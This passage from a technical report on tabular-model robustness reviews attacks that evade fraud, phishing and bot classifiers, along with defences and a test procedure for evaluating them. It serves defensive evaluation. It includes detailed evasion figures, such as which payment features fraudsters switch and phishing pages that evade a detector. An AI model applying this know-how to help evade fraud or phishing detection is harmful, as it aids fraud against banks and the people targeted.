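Later evidence also suggests that feature rules protect a model less than first reported. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that rules learned from phishing data make a model more robust, because their attacks succeeded on at most 60% of rows once they enforced the rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues learned the same kind of rules for the same 10 features and attacked their own network with a method called CaFA. 87.6% of the altered rows obeyed the rules and fooled the network. When CaFA had no access to the rules, 77.7% still did both, because it changes few features and so breaks few relations between them.

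Nassiri and colleagues (2026) attacked tabular foundation models using a substitute network, so their results are only a lower bound on the damage an adaptive attack could do.

### Attackers who make large changes or have limited money

All the budgets so far limit distance, but *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* argues that a fraudster may care more about what the changes cost. Raising a payment from $200 to $2,000 is a large change in any norm, but it makes the fraud more profitable. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone costs money but has no natural distance. The paper defines the attacker's utility as the gain from a successful attack minus the cost of the changes, so an attacker who stands to gain more can afford to change more.

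The researchers tested this on about 600,000 card payments in which the attacker could change only the card type, the email domain and the device type. When the attacker could spend at most $10 per payment, the greedy search succeeded on 45% of the test payments, averaged over logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet. The success rate rose to 57% with a $30 limit and 68% with no limit. Successful attacks on TabNet made an average profit of about $125.

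Clipping does nothing here because every card type and device is a permitted value, and ordinary Gaussian noise exposes the model to almost no category switches. Noise still shrinks the weights on those columns, which could make a switch less effective. But even if it made every successful attack 30% more expensive, matching the largest increase in the 2017 image tests, it would probably stop few attacks. Tripling the budget from $10 to $30 raised the success rate by only 11 percentage points.

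Clipping is more useful against an attacker who can change a few numeric features by any amount. On an unclipped linear model, such an attacker can reach any score by changing one feature with a non-zero weight. With clipping, an attacker who can change k features can move the score in their favour by at most the sum of the k largest values of |wⱼ|rⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of feature j and rⱼ is the distance from its current value to its bound in the direction that helps the attacker.

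Noise training can reduce the weights in that sum, so the two measures can work together. In the earlier example of ten columns that carry the same signal, spreading the weight evenly raises the change needed in a single column from 0.2 to 2.0. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 usually allows a change of 0.2 but blocks one of 2.0, which an unclipped model would accept. Together, the two measures stop an attacker who can falsify only one of the ten columns, which neither does alone.

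Ben-Tov and colleagues studied a more careful attacker, who changes few features and moves each numeric one by at most a thirtieth of its range, which for the bank is about €3,300 of income. The attacker can change a categorical feature to any other category. The attack, called CaFA, scales each step to the feature's range and then freezes the least useful features one at a time, so successful attacks alter 15% to 30% of the features on average.

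The researchers also tried CaFA on 11 real phishing pages. They edited the web addresses and page code by hand, using the altered rows as a guide, and about 55% of the pages evaded the detector while looking the same to a visitor. CaFA keeps every feature within its allowed range, so clipping to that range would not have affected it. Training with noise of σ = 0.1, three times the size of the numeric changes, might make those changes less effective, but the attacker could still change categorical features.

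### Removing the features an attacker can change

There is an even cheaper defence against these attackers, which is to replace every feature they can change with zero in both training and use. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* uses this as a baseline. No attacker within the assumed limits can affect such a model, and the only cost is accuracy:

| Task | Ordinary model | Changeable features removed | Random guessing |
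|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Detecting card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting home loan repayment | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For the Twitter task, removing the features reduced accuracy so little that the researchers saw little and perhaps nothing to gain from a better defence. Removal is also the extreme form of both measures in this report. Clipping a feature to a range of zero width makes it constant, and in linear regression the weight on a feature shrinks to zero as its noise grows without limit. Moderate noise or clipping on the features attackers can change is useful only if it preserves more accuracy than removing them.

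On the card payments, adversarial training against attackers with $30 to spend produced a model that was about 66% accurate, below the 68.5% from removing the three features. On the home loans, training against attackers with a fixed budget sometimes increased the profit of attackers who adjusted their spending to the size of the loan. Training against profit-seeking attackers instead cut the attack's success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy. A proposal for noise or clipping should therefore include a test against an attacker who weighs costs against gains.

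### A test procedure

The following steps apply to noise training, clipping or both:

1. State which features the attacker can change, by how much in original units or money, and which rules valid rows obey. Assume that the attacker knows the model, the noise level and the bounds.
2. Train an ordinary model, a noise-trained model and a model without the changeable features, each from several random starts. Test the first two with and without clipping. Set the thresholds so that every version refuses the same share of honest applicants.
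3. Attack each version from scratch. Use CAPGD or a similar attack on neural networks, with straight-through gradients or reachable intervals for clipping. If the model adds noise at prediction time, average the gradients and allow repeated submissions.
4. Run a search such as MOEVA on every version, including trees. Keep doubling the number of rounds until robust accuracy stops falling.
5. Add a cost-limited attacker who can switch categories and make large changes to a few features.
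6. Compare the attacks with random noise of the same size and with rows made for the other versions. If either fools the model on rows where the main attack fails, strengthen the main attack.
7. Remove the budget and let the attack change every feature within the box. It should then succeed on every row, unless the model gives the same answer throughout the box.
8. Count a row as robust only if the model classifies it correctly to begin with and no valid row from any of the attacks changes the answer. Report this share at several budgets, next to clean accuracy.
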